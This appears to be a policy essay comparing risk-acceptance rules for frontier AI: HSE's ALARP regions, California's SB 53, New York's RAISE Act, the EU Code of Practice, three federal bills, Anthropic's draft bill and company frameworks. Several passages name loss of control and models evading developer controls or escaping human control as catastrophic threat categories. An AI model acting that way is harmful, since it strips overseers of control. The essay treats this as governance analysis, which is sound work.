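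The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. A limit on estimated risk also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate each step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, which would make the overall estimate harder to manipulate. Another objection is that a general-purpose technology has too many uses for its developer to be responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which harms count, for example large disasters from a single event with no downstream company to hold responsible. Finally, a threshold requires hard judgments about the value of lives and of future generations, though companies already make those judgments, without announcing them, whenever they release a model.

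Koessler and colleagues concluded that companies should define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and mostly rely on the capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator decided that no model may add more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic that kills a million people. Modellers might estimate that a model able to guide novices through every step of causing such an epidemic would add 1 in 10,000 without safeguards. That ability would become the capability threshold, and any model that reached it would need safeguards that cut the added risk at least tenfold. The company could then test each new model for the ability instead of estimating the risk of an epidemic every time. The original estimate would still be just as uncertain, but critics would know what it was.

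Koessler and colleagues also reproduced the ALARP diagram as an example of using two thresholds together. They noted complaints that ALARP is vague and stifles innovation. As long as risk estimates remain poor, they would let a risk threshold inform a decision but not determine it. A company that exceeded a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

Koessler and colleagues gave less help with deciding how much risk is acceptable. Other industries are a poor guide, because the yearly chance they accept of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Shipping regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit should justify one death, and measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubted that this would work for AI, since a scientific advance can be worth much more to society than to the company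 that sells the model.

Companies and lawmakers have mostly followed the last part of this advice. They rely on capability thresholds but have rarely said what level of risk those thresholds are meant to achieve.

### The laws already passed

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers the largest frontier developers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

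California's definition specifies how bad an event must be, but its only guidance on probability is the word "material". HSE's societal limit also uses 50 deaths, but it includes a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. California's definition also puts 51 serious injuries in the same category as human extinction. If HSE's limit were extended with a slope of −1, so that the maximum frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, extinction would have to be 160 million times less likely than an accident that killed 50 people.

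SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they set thresholds and choose safeguards, and report serious incidents. It doesn't forbid anyone to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so a developer can reduce its exposure to fines by committing to less. Each developer therefore decides how much risk is acceptable and how to weigh it against benefits.

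When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. A company can drop a voluntary policy at any time, but SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons.

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. This set a legal test for acceptable risk, but didn't specify a probability. Courts might well have considered benefits when deciding what was unreasonable, as they often do in negligence cases. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's law. The legal research group LawAI describes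 both laws as imposing transparency and incident-reporting requirements. As in California, the developer judges the risk and decides how much weight to give benefits.

The European Union comes closest to requiring companies to define acceptable risk. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must show the regulator in some other way that they comply.

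Companies that sign must say in advance how they will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. For the main risks, they define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, and they may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. They must also allow a safety margin, partly because their tests may have missed something. If a risk isn't acceptable, they must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

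The company still chooses the tiers, and the Code sets no maximum probability. It also has no formula for weighing benefits, so a company that wanted to rely on them would have to defend doing so to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the Act, measures must be "proportionate to the risks" and take account of their severity and probability. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask a company for its probability estimate, and the Commission can fine the company or restrict the model if it finds the answer inadequate.

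### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal bills pending in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. Under the July 2026 version, a developer's safeguards are acceptable when they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Private verifiers, licensed by a new Commerce official, would use this benchmark in their assessments (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

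This is the economists' approach written into a bill, and it sets no upper limit on the risk. Suppose a verifier valued a model's benefits at $1 trillion a year and a life at $10 million, the figure Jones uses. The benefits would be worth 100,000 lives and would outweigh a yearly extinction risk of up to 1 in 80,000. If the benefits were worth $10 trillion, the acceptable risk would rise to 1 in 8,000, which is above HSE's individual limit for the public.

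The definition also counts safeguards as adequate once the benefits exceed the risk, even if another inexpensive measure would halve the remaining risk. A more useful model would therefore need fewer safeguards, which is an outcome ALARP is designed to prevent.

An auditor trained to test whether a model can help make a virus would also have to decide what future medicines are worth, which would be a strange job for them.

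*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes a separate emergency power in the July bill that let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's training or deployment. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also require limits on how fast a company's models became more capable. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately,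 but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

Under both bills, the weight given to benefits would depend on the standards and on how officials applied them, but the government would at least make that judgment. In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked for the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

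American officials have already been deciding which models the public can use. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI launched a model as a limited preview at the government's request, and the administration later cleared it for broad release. The Center for American Progress sees this as government approval of frontier releases in practice. This is surprising because, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts, US AI policy had centred on removing regulation to stay ahead of China. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the practice. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether officials compared the risk with a limit, with the benefits or with what China might do.

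### Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for governments. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Outside evaluators would review the results. A government agency could seek fines or restrictions if an assessment found that a model posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with its safeguards. The framework's definition of catastrophic risk follows SB 53, but it sets no numerical threshold for a significant risk.

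Politico published a draft bill based on these proposals on 16 October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of the Politico story, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), adds that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

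Which models qualify depends largely on what "imminent" means. If it means that harm must be likely soon, a model with a 1% chance of causing extinction within ten years might not qualify, even though that risk is about ten times HSE's individual limit. The same model could easily qualify if the danger only has to exist already. A limit stated as a probability would remove this ambiguity.

The draft also makes benefits part of the decision to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the Department or to the independent evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, to users and to the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the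 court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The wording does favour the developer, though a judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since it is the reason for the case. The court would also have to count the developer's own losses, which HSE would ignore for a risk above the upper limit.

The draft was looser on evaluators than Anthropic's June proposals, which had suggested exploring a licensing system and finding ways to keep evaluators financially independent. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

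Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics a few days later. He said the thresholds came directly from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. On blocking, he said courts should be able to act quickly, as they can on urgent occupational safety or chemical risks, but that such a substantial power needed safeguards against abuse. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would revise the bill.

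In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejected the comparison. He argued that workplace and chemical hazards are ordinary dangers where harms can be weighed against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He thinks the government should stop the model first and argue in court afterwards. The comparison may help his case, because HSE's inspectors can prohibit dangerous work immediately and the company can appeal later. Cimino's worry about abuse is still reasonable. The United States has no independent AI regulator with a history like HSE's, and an official who could halt any model without giving reasons could use that power to punish a company for something else.

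### What the companies say they accept

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tie safeguards to capability thresholds. None of the versions described here states a maximum probability of catastrophe.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic originally committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels", but it didn't define those levels. By 2024, the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same capability threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's addition to the risk would then be small. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also made its commitment to delay development depend on both the danger and whether it was in the lead.

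Anthropic also cites a benefit that no regulator's formula would include. Hashim describes its long-standing argument that a leading AI company can take part in policy discussions in Washington and use that position to push for better policy. If that is a reason to accept the risk of building frontier models, the benefit depends on how the company uses its influence, which was partly what the dispute over the draft bill was about.

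OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, a much higher threshold than California's. Before releasing a model that reaches a "High" capability, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its leaders decide what is sufficient after an internal safety group advises them. The policy is meant to make beneficial uses possible, but it has no rule for weighing benefits against the remaining risk.

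OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its own conditions require it to confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, relies on a "safety case", a written argument that a model's risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. The company warns that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on what others do. Google's wider AI principles mention benefits explicitly. Koessler and colleagues quote the 2018 version, under which Google would proceed with something materially risky only where "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". They call this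 a very vague risk threshold. The word "substantially" favours safety, a little like a disproportion factor, but Google itself judges whether the benefits are large enough.

All three companies therefore allow themselves to accept more risk because of what a rival does. HSE has no such rule for chemical plants, and a company that skipped a reasonable precaution could not defend itself by arguing that another plant was more dangerous.

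### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and explained each of the 780 scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The companies did particularly poorly on acceptable risk. Every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, which the researchers wanted stated as a maximum probability and severity of harm. Companies tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored near zero on finding previously unidentified risks. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as important as pausing development.

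Stelling and colleagues give a good practical reason for companies to state their risk tolerance. A company's safeguards imply a tolerance even if it doesn't state one, but outsiders can't easily tell when an unstated tolerance changes. They found policy revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. If a company had published a limit of 1 in 100,000, it would have had to publish a larger number to weaken it.

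The scores are based on documents, and a company could have a vague policy and careful engineers, or a precise policy that nobody follows. The researchers acknowledge that they looked for commitments and didn't judge how good they were. All six did the work at SaferAI, which campaigns for stronger risk management, and they based their criteria on a framework that some of them had helped write. A different group might have chosen different weights. But a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards can't fully explain the low scores.

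Even this imaginary company would have scored only 39% on risk analysis, which includes setting a tolerance, compared with 75% on governance. Companies can copy audits and risk committees from banks, but they have nobody to copy when setting an acceptable chance of catastrophe.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a baseline, such as the risk from existing tools or rival models. Under a marginal risk rule, a company may release a model if it adds little enough risk, however large the total risk is.

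There is a good argument for judging an AI model by the risk it adds to what already exists, because decisions about the model can change only that added risk. If a model explains something dangerous that any student can find in a library, withholding the explanation protects nobody. Kapoor and colleagues made this point about openly downloadable models in 2024, when many warnings about AI and biological weapons didn't compare the models with a web search. Defenders of this approach can also argue that once a rival's equivalent model is permanently available online, a company that holds its own back gives up the benefits and prevents almost nothing. If only careful companies hold back, the careless ones gain customers and influence.

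Small permitted increases in risk compound when each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, and developers may release any model that raises the current risk by no more than 10%. If they released one model a month, each raising the risk by the full 10%, every release would comply, but the yearly risk would reach about 1 in 10,000 after two years and 1 in 1,000 after four.

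Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. This makes the total risk grow more slowly. If each release could add only one in a million, the same 48 releases would bring the risk to about 1 in 17,000. The risk would still have grown nearly sixfold without anyone deciding that the new total was acceptable.

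They also point out that much depends on whether the baseline is the world without AI, with today's AI, or with the AI that rivals are expected to release next year. If every company uses the last baseline, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Fixing the baseline at a date prevents some of this. OpenAI's 2025 framework measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so later models don't make the next one look harmless. The EU Code lets a company do less testing if its model is at least as safe as an earlier reference model, but the reference model must either predate the Code or have gone through the full process. Both rules still need a limit on total risk. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax safeguards when a rival does, which allows the baseline to move again, although a condition about overall risk is meant to prevent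 that.

The defenders' argument is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist needs only one capable model, so a second, similar one may add very little risk. But if each model has its own chance of escaping human control, a second model adds another chance of disaster, which the first model's existence doesn't justify. Even for misuse, the argument is strongest when the rival model is already on thousands of private computers. If the rival offers its model only through its servers, a regulator can still require both companies to improve their safeguards.

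### Where the rules fall in the three regions

| Rule or proposal | Test for acceptable risk | Who applies it | Role of benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 and RAISE | The developer's own thresholds | The developer | Up to the developer |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer's own measurable tiers | The developer, supervised by the AI Office | The developer would have to justify using them |
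| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Licensed private verifiers | Decisive |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | A federal regulator | Depends on the approval rules |
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards | The Commerce Department | Depends on the standards |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No foreseeable, imminent risk above the damage or casualty figures | A federal court | The court must consider the harm from blocking |
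| HSE's framework | Below the upper limit and ALARP | The duty-holder, supervised by HSE | None above the limit, except in exceptional cases |

The powers to block a model are the nearest equivalent to HSE's unacceptable region. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because officials would set the standard and no company could release a model that failed it. The EU Code also works as an upper limit, but each company decides where to set it. The July FRONTIER text sets no upper limit, and Anthropic's draft allows benefits to count in deciding whether a risk is unacceptable, the one decision from which HSE normally excludes them.

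Filters based on size serve some of the same purpose as the broadly acceptable region. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and smaller models are mostly exempt from the extra duties. Koessler and colleagues accept a compute threshold as a first filter but not as a measure of acceptable risk. Anthropic concedes in its June framework that developers may eventually need less computing power to train dangerous models, in which case such a model could fall below the threshold.

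AI laws and company policies cover the middle region least, where a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), because capability thresholds don't require developers to keep looking for better safeguards. A developer whose model falls just short of a threshold may have no further duty, even if a cheap precaution is available.

The EU's AI Act imposes something more like ALARP on "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of these systems must eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. An equivalent duty for frontier models could supplement the capability thresholds companies already use, without requiring an estimate of the total risk.

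Even such a duty would apply to one developer or one model at a time, like every rule in the table, so it wouldn't limit how many companies run the risk at once.
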